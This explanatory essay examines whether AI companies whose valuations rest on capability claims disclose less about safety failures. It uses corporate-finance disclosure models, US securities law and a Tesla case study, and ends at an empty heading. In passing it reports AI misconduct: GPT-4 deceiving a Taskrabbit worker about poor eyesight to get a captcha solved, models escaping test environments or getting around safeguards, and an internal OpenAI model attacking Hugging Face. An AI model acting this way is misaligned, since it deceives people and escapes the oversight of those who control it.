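# How valuations that depend on capability claims affect what AI companies disclose about safety

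## What does it mean for a company's value to depend on a capability claim?

A capability claim is a statement about what a company's AI can do now or will do by some date, such as that a car will drive with nobody watching the road or that a model will do a researcher's job. Investors pay for such claims. In June 2022, Elon Musk said that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero" (Electrek, 2022). In August 2026, Wall Street was pricing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on revenue it might earn two years later, according to Wang in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. A company has a capability-dependent valuation if its price would fall steeply once investors stopped believing its capability claims.

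Safety disclosure means telling investors, regulators, customers or the public about an AI system's incidents, test failures or limitations. The people who know most about how a system fails usually work for the company that built it. If the company's valuation depends on a claim about what the system can do, and bad news about the system would undermine that claim, the company has a reason to withhold the news. Whether companies act on that reason is an empirical question. This incentive arises mostly for makers of self-driving vehicles and for frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

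### Splitting a price in two

A simple formula gives "depends on" an exact sense:

V = B + pS

Here V is the company's value, B is the value of its present business, S is the extra value it would have if the promised capability arrived, and p is the probability investors assign to that happening. The illustrative figures below, in billions of dollars, are for a driverless-taxi company and an office-software company, each worth $1,000 billion.

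| | Driverless-taxi company | Office-software company |
|---|---|---|
| Present business (B) | 200 | 900 |
| Extra value if the capability arrives (S) | 1,600 | 200 |
| Probability investors give it (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price (V) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the price resting on the capability (pS/V) | 80% | 10% |
| Loss if p falls by 0.02 | 32 | 4 |
| Loss if p falls to zero | 800 | 100 |

News that lowers p from 0.50 to 0.48 costs the taxi company $32 billion and the software company $4 billion. The loss is S multiplied by the change in p, so it doesn't depend on the value of the present business. p is the probability investors assign, which may differ from the engineers' estimate. If the taxi company's engineers privately put the chance at 0.4, convincing investors that they are right would cost the company $160 billion. The same gap would cost the software company $20 billion.

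An earlier version of this split comes from corporate finance. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) wrote the value of a firm as V = V(A) + V(G), where V(A) is the market value of assets already in place and V(G) is the present value of future investment opportunities. Myers wanted to explain why growth opportunities support less debt than existing assets do, and treated each opportunity as an option. The company can pay a cost I later to get an asset, and will do so only if the asset is worth more than I. Myers valued the option by taking the gain (asset value minus I) in each future state of the world where the company would invest, multiplying it by today's price of a dollar delivered in that state, and adding up the results.

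B + pS reduces all those states to two, one in which the capability arrives and one in which it does not. As in the fuller model, S must be net of what the company still has to spend to build the capability, and a p inferred from the share price reflects investors' attitudes to risk and waiting as well as their forecast. Myers added that the line between assets in place and growth opportunities is "more one of degree than kind", since nearly every asset needs further spending before it pays off. The line between B and S is also one of degree. Customers who buy a driver-assistance package today are part of the present business, but some of them may be paying for the upgrade they expect next year.

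US securities law uses a similar calculation. Information is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. For uncertain events, the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks. The test considers how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company, which NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarizes as probability multiplied by magnitude. By that reasoning, a failure that lowers p by 0.02 is far more likely to be material at the taxi company than at the software company, even if the two failures are technically identical. The Court has also unanimously rejected a drug company's argument that reports of harm from its product could be material only if they were statistically significant. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court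 Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* describes the case, in which the company, Matrixx, had withheld such reports about its main product.

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares public records of AI incidents with company filings, uses a narrower definition that requires harm, such as Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die. The definition used here also covers a model that escapes its test environment without harming anyone. A test failure is a bad result in a trial that the company ran or commissioned. A known limitation is a weakness that the company knows about and that isn't tied to a particular date. For example, engineers may know that a car's cameras struggle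 in low sun, whether or not anyone has crashed because of it.

Incidents, test failures and limitations differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An incident often leaves evidence with the police, a victim or a newspaper, so a researcher can compare the company's account with what happened. Test failures and limitations may appear only in the company's own records, in which case outsiders can't tell whether the company is withholding something or has nothing to report. The evidence on disclosure therefore covers incidents more than testing, although companies can probably conceal more about testing.

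Investors, regulators, customers and the public get their information through different channels, and a company can be frank in one but not in another. Investors can read securities filings. A listed US company's annual report has a section on risk factors, which lists what could harm the investment, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration document, the S-1. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised prospective buyers to search Anthropic's S-1 for material safety incidents and details of testing and monitoring. Private companies don't have to publish such filings. When OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) complained in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the two revealed less about their finances and operations than listed companies do. They wanted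 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to specify which AI incidents are material. Their own list includes systemic model failures, changes to safety guardrails and major outages, so not everything on it concerns safety.

Regulators may receive reports that nobody else sees, so a company that has disclosed nothing publicly may still have told officials everything. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. California's *SB 53* (2025) set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempted those reports from public records law.

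Customers learn something from using the product, but the public mostly relies on what the company chooses to publish. For a frontier AI developer, the main document is the system card (or model card), which reports a model's tests, risks and limitations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likens system cards to product labels and says that companies volunteer them. That was true for years but is now only partly true, because SB 53 obliges frontier developers to publish a transparency report, which they may put inside a system card, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

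### Lies, half-truths, silence and delay

Suppose one of the taxi company's cars runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The company lies if it says its cars have had no collisions. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out, and the company tells one if it celebrates a million miles without a death and does not mention the cyclist. It is silent if it says nothing about its safety record. It delays if it reports the collision only after selling a batch of new shares.

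Investors' legal remedies depend heavily on which of these the company did. The SEC's Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the company's own statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored a fuel oil with a sulfur content of nearly 3%. A United Nations agency had adopted a 0.5% cap for shipping fuel, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it later announced that customers were contracting for less storage, its shares fell 41%. The Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even of something that SEC rules required the company to disclose. They need a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that fails to make a required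 disclosure, and the law is stricter about registration statements such as the S-1, where leaving out a required material fact can create liability by itself.

A plaintiff in a fraud case must also show scienter, meaning intent to deceive or extreme recklessness. Some capability claims are puffery, praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. Many of the rest are forecasts, which a US rule called the safe harbor often shields from investors' lawsuits. A company can therefore say a lot about what its system will do and very little about how it fails without breaking any of these rules. If valuation affects disclosure, it is more likely to lead companies to withhold or delay information than to lie.

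Delayed disclosure is hard to see in a single case, but it leaves a pattern in share prices. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) reasons that if managers release good news immediately but let bad news accumulate to some threshold, prices should fall more on bad news than they rise on good news, and finds that they do. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) summarizes a study in which executives reported good news quickly but held bad news until the media were already full of bad economic news.

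### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the more a company's price depends on a capability claim, the less the company voluntarily discloses about failures that bear on whether the claim is true. It is limited to voluntary disclosure because reports required by law show little about what the company would have disclosed otherwise. It is limited to failures that bear on the claim because the pressure should be selective. For example, a self-driving car company should feel this pressure about crashes, which count against the claim that its cars can drive themselves, but not about a leak of customers' billing addresses.

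Stated this way, the hypothesis fails if companies like the taxi company disclose their crashes as readily as companies like the software company disclose comparable errors. It would also count against the hypothesis if a company's disclosure habits stayed the same while the share of its price that rests on S grew, or if the company were just as reticent about the billing addresses. A practical difficulty is that there may be little disclosure to reduce. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

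That low figure fits the first rival explanation, which is that companies hide failures whatever their valuation. Researchers cannot observe managers' private bad news, so *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) estimates it from short interest, the volume of bets that a share will fall. Companies with more private bad news by this measure disclosed less of it, which suggests that managers generally withhold bad news. This tendency was stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price, and weaker where lawsuits were a greater threat. The study therefore gives some support both to a general tendency to withhold and to a further effect of the share price. It did not single out AI companies, and an incentive to support the share price is not the same as a large S.

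Researchers disagree about whether a stake in the share price makes managers disclose less. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* contrasts the findings of Kothari and colleagues with earlier work by Nagar and others, in which managers with more equity disclosed more. Markets may also reward openness. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, λσ, where σ measures how widely the outcomes could vary and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Under this formula, a disclosure that reduces σ can raise the price even if the news is mildly bad. They add that λ is low during periods of AI hype, which would shrink the reward for disclosure when capability claims add the most to valuations.

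The second rival is that warning of danger can raise a price. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that talk of extinction also advertises the technology's power. The journalist Kirsten Korosec made a similar point in a TechCrunch discussion, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). She said that accounts of models breaking their limits may serve to display capability, even if the people giving them are sincerely worried. In the formula, a frightening test result can raise p.

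OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 may be an example. It described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the hiring site Taskrabbit to solve a captcha. According to Quanta Magazine, the card left out that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and operated the website for it. If so, the omission made the model look more capable and more dangerous than it was, the opposite of what we would expect under the hypothesis.

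Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane was not convinced. He thought recent incidents, including an internal OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, looked more like companies losing control than like publicity. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Fortune (2026) observed that engineers, business customers and investors took Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence, but governments heard it too. In June 2026 the US barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. A Financial Times count in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted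 that both companies' valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, so such a ban cuts S.

The two effects can offset each other. If a frontier AI developer had the taxi company's figures, an alarming test result that raised p from 0.50 to 0.52 would add $32 billion to its price. If the government responded with restrictions that cut S by 5%, the price would become 200 + 0.52 × 1,520, or about $990 billion, which is $10 billion less than before the company announced the result.

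The hypothesis and this second rival make different predictions only about failures that could suggest advanced capability. If evidence of danger attracts investors, a developer should willingly publish a test in which its model gets around its safeguards, but still say little about one in which the model makes bookkeeping errors. The two make nearly the same prediction about a driverless car that hits a cyclist, since few investors would take the collision as a sign of how advanced the car is.

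## Why would such a valuation make a company say less about its failures?

A company whose price would fall on bad news has a reason to withhold it. But if investors know that the company has test results and isn't publishing them, they can guess that the results are bad and mark the price down anyway. Whether a high valuation leads to silence therefore depends on whether staying silent would keep the price from falling.

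### Unraveling

Suppose companies test their driving software, and each company's result determines its value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A company can publish its result for free or say nothing, but it can't lie, because anyone can check a published result. If no company published, investors would pay the average, 0.5, for each one. Companies worth more than 0.5 would then publish to get their full value. The companies still silent would be worth 0.25 on average, so those worth between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The average for the silent companies would then fall to 0.125, and this would continue until only a company worth nothing had no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling.

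Vague statements fail for the same reason. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman assumed the seller was a monopolist who would never meet the same customer again, and so had the most to gain from misleading people. He found that even this seller does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and assumes the salesman withholds only very unfavorable facts.

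If this argument held for the driverless-taxi company, its $1,000 billion price would give it no reason to hide a failed test, because investors would assume the worst about anything it left out. But the argument holds only if publication is free and investors know that the company has a result. Milgrom pointed out that the second condition is strong. In effect, investors must be able to verify the company's statement "I have reported everything I know."

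Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a developer's safety report can make the same inference if they know how many tests the developer ran, but not if they see ten good results and don't know about the other ninety.

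### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, c. The cost may be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the harm from competitors learning it. A detailed crash report, for example, might show rivals how a car's sensors work. In the version that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives, a company publishes only if its value is at least some threshold T, and T satisfies

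T − c = the average value of companies below T

At the threshold T, what a company keeps after paying c to publish, T − c, equals what investors pay for a silent company, which is the average value below T. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent and investors value each of them at 0.1. Investors know that silent companies have bad news, but the companies with the mildest bad news don't find it worth paying to separate themselves from the others.

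In this model, a larger valuation leads a company to withhold the same share of its results or a smaller one. The promised capability could be worth up to $1,600 billion to the taxi company and up to $200 billion to the office-software company, or nothing to either. If a test result could put its value anywhere in that range, and publishing costs either company $10 billion, both withhold results that put it below $20 billion. Those are the worst 10% of possible results for the software company but only the worst 1.25% for the taxi company. Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that the cost ought to depend on the company's value. If the cost rose in proportion to the most the capability could be worth, the two companies would withhold the same share of their results.

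### When investors don't know what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that could move the share price but would not change the company's future earnings, which rules out competitive harm as the reason. One answer is that investors may not know whether managers have anything to disclose. When managers say nothing, investors can't tell whether they have no information or have bad news (Jung and Kwon, 1988, *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*).

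Take the scale from 0 to 1 again, and let q be the probability that the company has a result. A company with a result publishes if its value is at least t. The silent companies are then a mixture. Companies without a result have weight 1 − q and an average value of 1/2. Companies hiding a result have weight qt and an average value of t/2. Investors pay the average over the mixture:

price of silence = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

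A company exactly at the threshold gets the same price whether it publishes or not, so the price of silence must equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability that the company has a result (q) | Share of possible results it would withhold (t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
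| 0.25 | 46% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

At q = 0.75, a company with a result withholds it if the result is in the worst third of possible results. As q approaches 1, t falls to zero and unraveling returns. Because some companies really have no result, investors can't take silence as proof of a bad one, so companies with bad results can stay silent too.

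The middle column also shows the price of a silent company, which equals t. A silent company is valued at 0.41 if investors think there is an even chance that it ran the test, and at only 0.09 if they are almost certain that it did. A company with bad news therefore benefits from a reputation for not testing much.

If testing were free and left no trace, every company would test, because it could publish a good result and withhold a bad one. At q = 0.5, a company that tested in secret would be valued at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 for one that never tested. But tests cost money and leave records, which can be used in a lawsuit to show what managers knew. If the engineers already expect a result below the threshold, the company gains nothing by running the test and creates evidence against itself. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid testing when they already suspect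 a problem.

Smith thinks the model suits clinical trials better than earnings forecasts, because trial results are verifiable and arrive at times outsiders can't predict, whereas a company always knows something about its own earnings. By the same reasoning, the model suits an AI developer's internal tests better than a taxi company's crashes. Outsiders may not know whether a developer has tested an AI model for a particular weakness, but everyone knows that a company running thousands of cars has crash records, so q is close to 1 and silence about crashes should look bad.

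Multiplying all the values by 1,600 raises the threshold in dollars 1,600-fold but leaves the table unchanged, because the company still withholds the same share of results. Smith proves the equivalent for values that follow a bell curve, where the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average value or the spread. A wider spread gives the company more reason to hide bad results, because they are worse, but it also makes investors more suspicious of silence, and the two effects cancel exactly. So doubt about what a company knows can explain why companies hide failures, but not why a company with a larger capability-dependent valuation would hide more of them. That would require something in the calculation to stay fixed while the valuation grows.

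### The chance of getting caught

One candidate is the penalty for concealment. Suppose that disclosing a failure would cost the company L in lost value. If the company says nothing, outsiders discover the failure with probability d. The company then loses L anyway, plus a penalty F that covers fines, legal damages and lost trust. The expected cost of silence is d(L + F), and silence pays when this is less than L, or

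L(1 − d) > dF

The left side is the loss the company expects to avoid, and the right side is the penalty it expects to pay. Take the failure that lowers investors' probability of success by 0.02, and let d be 0.5 and F be $10 billion for both companies.

| | Driverless-taxi company | Office-software company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from disclosing (L) | $32 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by silence, L(1 − d) | $16 billion | $2 billion |
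| Expected penalty, dF | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Stay silent | Disclose |
| Probability of discovery above which disclosure is cheaper | 76% | 29% |

The two companies have the same price, failure and penalty, but they make opposite choices because more of the taxi company's price depends on the capability.

The result assumes that F is fixed and that d is the same for both companies. If the penalty were a multiple m of the loss, as it might be if courts based damages on how far the shares fell, the condition would become 1 − d > dm. This doesn't depend on L, so the two companies would behave alike. The chance of discovery, d, could also differ between them, because short sellers, who profit when a share falls, and journalists have more reason to investigate a company whose price could collapse. If that raised the taxi company's d above 76%, disclosing would be cheaper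 for it too.

The condition also leaves out investors' suspicion, which the earlier models depend on. If investors mark down a silent company by some fraction of L before learning anything, silence saves the company less. With the figures above, the taxi company is still better off silent unless that markdown reaches about $22 billion.

Managers may withhold their worst results even when they expect outside news. Guttman and Kremer (2024) modeled a manager who may have information and must decide whether to disclose it before seeing a news report that may be true or false. In equilibrium, the manager always discloses values above an upper threshold, never discloses those below a lower one, and sometimes discloses those in between.

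A company's response to a leak can also show that it was hiding something. Jung and Kwon considered the case where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, they reveal that they had it all along. For example, a taxi company might publish reassuring crash statistics the day after a newspaper reports a collision.

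### Overvalued shares and executives' pay

L is largest when managers know that investors are badly wrong. For the taxi company whose engineers privately put the chance of success at 0.4, L is $160 billion. With the same $10 billion penalty, silence would pay unless the chance of discovery exceeded 94%.

In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), the financial economist Michael Jensen called shares overvalued when the company could not, except by luck, produce the results that would justify their price. Its managers can admit that the price is too high and take the blame when it falls, or they can try to look as though they are meeting expectations. Jensen thought that many choose the second course, and that it leads from flattering accounts to wasteful investment and sometimes to fraud. The usual remedies for bad management don't work well here. Paying managers in shares gives them a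 larger stake in keeping the price up. A takeover bidder can make money by buying a badly run company and fixing it, but not by buying an overpriced company and correcting its price.

Efraim Benmelech, Eugene Kandel and Pietro Veronesi modeled a related problem in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (2010). In their model, a chief executive learns privately that the company's growth opportunities have worsened. Pay in shares makes the executive work harder but also gives a reason to hide the bad news. To hide it, the executive has to keep investing as if the opportunities were still good. The shares become severely overvalued and later crash. The hidden news concerns future growth, and capability claims support the part of a company's share price that is based on expected growth. A driverless-taxi company, for example, might keep buying cars and opening depots after its engineers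 had lost confidence in the software.

The timing of pay matters as well as the amount. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* starts from the observation that share-based pay may fail to align managers' interests with shareholders' if it vests quickly, so that managers soon own the shares outright. Suppose that outsiders have an even chance of discovering the software company's failure eventually, but only a 10% chance within a year. An executive who can sell after a year compares the company's expected saving from silence, $3.6 billion, with its expected penalty, $1 billion, and prefers silence. The company's longer-term owners, who face the even chance of discovery, would prefer disclosure. Short vesting can therefore lead to concealment even where little of the share price depends on a capability. Where a pay award depends directly on the company's market value, as Elon Musk's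 does at Tesla, the executive shares in the loss of value that disclosure would cause.

Existing owners can also gain from a delay if the company is about to sell new shares. Suppose the taxi company raises $50 billion at its price of $1,000 billion and discloses the failure afterward. The new investors get 4.8% of a company that turns out to be worth $1,018 billion, including the cash they put in. Their stake is worth about $48.5 billion, so roughly $1.5 billion has passed from them to the earlier owners. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* summarizes research by Boehme, Fotak and May, which found that companies delay bad surprises to raise capital on better terms. Companies that pay for years of development by selling shares often have this opportunity.

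In the simple version of Dye's model, investors overpay for companies that hide bad results and underpay for silent companies that have none to hide, but these errors cancel out on average. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) found that this can change when some traders have private information. If investors are unsure whether the manager is informed, shares can trade above their expected cash flows. If the manager is certainly informed but disclosure is costly, shares trade below them. Doubt about what a company's managers know may therefore help create the overvaluation that Jensen described.

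### Evidence that managers withhold bad news

The best-known evidence comes from Kothari and colleagues, who found that share prices fall further on bad news than they rise on good news, and inferred that managers delay disclosing bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, an academic review of the study, they examined dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. They measured each reaction as a cumulative abnormal return, the movement in the share price around the announcement beyond what the wider market would predict. They also tested and rejected four other explanations for the difference in reactions.

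Leaks of good news could explain part of that difference, because they raise the price before the announcement. Leaking became harder in 2000, when the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bars companies from giving material information to favored analysts or investors before the public. The difference between reactions to good and bad news shrank after the rule took effect, which is consistent with leaks being part of the cause.

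Later researchers disputed how much the rule had changed. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes work by Stephen Baginski, Lisa Hinson and others, who noticed that around the same time as the rule, managers began forecasting a range of earnings instead of a single figure. Earlier studies overstated the rule's effect because they didn't account for this change. After correcting for it, Baginski's team found that managers were still delaying bad news, which is evidence that the problem exists and that the rule didn't solve it.

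A more troublesome criticism concerns how forecast news is measured. Many companies now issue forecasts together with their latest earnings, which makes it hard to tell how much of the news comes from the forecast. *Bundled forecasts in empirical accounting research* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2013) found that the usual way of calculating forecast news contains a material error, and that the error is related to variables that researchers often study. A study that sorts such forecasts into good and bad news may therefore misclassify some of them. The error doesn't affect the evidence from dividends.

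The theory also has trouble explaining how much bad news managers volunteer. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that fitted models of voluntary disclosure to data and found that the models couldn't account for how often managers forecast bad results. Overall, the evidence suggests that managers, on average, delay bad news but still disclose a good deal of it. All of this evidence concerns ordinary financial news, which has to come out within a few months, when the company reports its earnings. A failed safety test has no such deadline, so managers might delay disclosing it for much longer.

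Even a manager who intends to disclose bad news may gain by waiting. Stanford GSB describes research by Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Viral Acharya that explains this delay with a game-theoretic model. In Smith's summary, an approaching public announcement makes the option to wait valuable. A good announcement may lift the company's price and let the manager keep quiet, while a bad one makes the manager's own news look mild by comparison. A driverless-car company might hold back a poor safety result until a competitor has a serious crash.

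### Reasons to disclose anyway

The models in which managers withhold bad news assume that they care only about today's share price. Smith lists three reasons why managers might volunteer bad news if they also care about the future: a reputation for candor, the threat of lawsuits, and effects on customers and competitors.

A good reputation makes people believe a company's later good news, and it is also worth money in the product market. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a seller will keep its promises about quality if customers pay a premium for that quality, would leave if they found they had been cheated, and the future premiums are worth more than the seller could make by cheating once.

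This protection may be weakest where the pressure to conceal is strongest. Suppose a company would lose 5% of its present business if a cover-up were discovered. That would cost the office-software company $45 billion but the taxi company, which has fewer customers to lose, only $10 billion. But the taxi company's future depends on people being willing to ride in its cars and officials allowing them on the road. If the discovery lowered investors' estimate of its probability of success by another 0.02, the company would lose a further $32 billion. The total penalty would then be $42 billion and the expected penalty $21 billion, making disclosure cheaper than silence. The taxi company's choice therefore depends on whether investors would treat concealment as a passing embarrassment or as a reason to doubt the capability itself.

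Lawsuits raise F, and the search for evidence during a lawsuit can raise d. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that managers withheld less bad news where the threat of lawsuits was greater. Lawsuits deter executives less if the executives expect an insurer or future shareholders to pay.

Customers who want safety can reward it before anything goes wrong. Grossman showed that a warranty can signal quality when a seller can't prove it directly. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that they are likely. The operator of a driverless-car service could accept liability for every collision its software causes. This would be cheap for a company with safe software and ruinous for one without it. A warranty works less well for rare disasters, whose cost could exceed everything the company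 owns.

Competition can also give a company a reason to disclose failures. In Smith's account of the research on product markets, good news about a whole market attracts new competitors, so an established company may want to play down the market's prospects. Similarly, an AI developer might be willing to report that a problem is harder than expected if the report discourages others from trying to solve it. This applies only to difficulties that every company faces, because a failure peculiar to one company's system would encourage its rivals.

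A company can also promise to publish every test before it knows the results. In these models, if publishing is free, the average price is the same under any disclosure policy, because investors take the policy into account. The promise therefore costs the company nothing, on average, when it is made. But if a result is bad, publishing it lowers the price, and the company then has the same reasons to keep quiet as one that never promised. The promise binds the company only if breaking it would be easy to notice, for instance because an outside laboratory runs the tests and can publish the results itself.

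## What has Tesla promised about self-driving, and what has it disclosed about crashes?

Tesla is the closest real counterpart to the driverless-taxi company in the earlier examples. Most of its revenue comes from selling cars that people drive themselves, but investors also pay for the prospect of cars that need no driver. Its driver-assistance packages, Autopilot and the more expensive Full Self-Driving (FSD), steer and control speed while a human watches the road. In 2025 it began carrying passengers in its own Robotaxi cars. Tesla calls driving "unsupervised" when nobody has to watch.

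### How much of the price rests on autonomy

Musk's remark that Tesla would be worth "basically zero" without self-driving can't be literally true, since its existing business of selling more than a million cars a year is worth something. In 2022, ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, attributed about 60% of its forecast of Tesla's 2026 value to robotaxis. In 2024, it attributed almost 90% of its forecast for 2029 to them. ARK is one of Tesla's most enthusiastic backers, so these percentages are probably at the high end, but they suggest that robotaxis' share of Tesla's value was rising.

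Musk's pay now depends on the same prospect. In November 2025, shareholders approved an award worth up to $1 trillion. Its targets include a million operating robotaxis and 10 million active FSD subscriptions, according to Suvrat Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The full payout also requires Tesla's market value to reach $8.5 trillion. In December 2026, the robotaxi fleet had about 1,300 vehicles, or roughly 0.1% of the million-vehicle target.

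### The promises

The wording of the 2016 promises below comes from a federal court's decision in a customer lawsuit. Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes that decision at length. The promise about sleeping comes from an investor lawsuit that a judge dismissed in 2024, as Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* reported.

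| What Musk promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: the hardware for full self-driving is "in every car we make" | At once | In April 2026, Musk conceded that cars with the computer Tesla fitted from about 2019 to 2023 can't drive unsupervised |
| October 2016: a demonstration drive "all the way from LA to New York" | Within about a year | Tesla still hadn't provided the capability in August 2025 |
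| April 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | The first Robotaxi passengers rode in June 2025 |
| Drivers could "go to sleep" in their cars | 2020 | In October 2026, Tesla forecast unsupervised driving in customers' cars for about the second quarter of 2027 |
| January 2025: paid, unsupervised rides in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Rides began on time, in 10 to 12 cars with safety monitors aboard |

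The Austin service took about another year to match its description. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk) reported that the fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026) and 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2. It has also begun selling the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to a limited group of buyers (AFP, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026).

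Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is still well ahead of Tesla. Its cars had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Musk declared victory that October, after a week in which Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin. Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles as Tesla (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

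Tesla's two mileage announcements may not cover the same kinds of driving. The company didn't say whether the 10 million miles include trips with a safety monitor, or testing before paid rides began. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't calculate the crash rate for unmonitored trips, the figure that would best show whether Tesla has kept its promise.

### The computer in four million cars

Tesla took nearly ten years to concede that its 2016 statement about hardware was wrong. The statement stayed on its website until August 2024. That year Musk told investors that some customers who had bought FSD might need new hardware. In April 2026 he conceded that Hardware 3, the computer in about 4 million of Tesla's cars, couldn't support unsupervised driving.

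Tesla explained that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. Musk gave a different explanation at the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he said that Hardware 3's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data, was about one-eighth that of its successor, AI4. Tesla had designed it to have about a third. Musk blamed a component from another company and likened the problem to a hardware defect. Tesla had published figures of 68 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 224 for AI4. By Musk's ratio, Hardware 3 had about 28 gigabytes per second, or about 40% of its published bandwidth.

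Musk didn't say when Tesla discovered the fault, so it is unclear whether the company concealed it. But the timing fits the incentive to do so. In 2019, owners were supposed to be able to turn these cars into robotaxis, so admitting that their computers were inadequate would have made investors less confident that driverless cars would arrive. By 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were using newer hardware, and the main risk of the same admission was having to pay for upgrades.

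Even then, Tesla avoided the subject when it could. Before each earnings call, small shareholders submit questions and vote on them, with votes weighted by the shares they hold. For the October 2026 call, the fifth-ranked question asked when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, found that the company read out nine questions, including two that had consistently ranked lower, but not this one. Tesla answered a question about when customers' cars would drive unsupervised but didn't mention that millions of those cars wouldn't do so.

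### What Tesla told its customers

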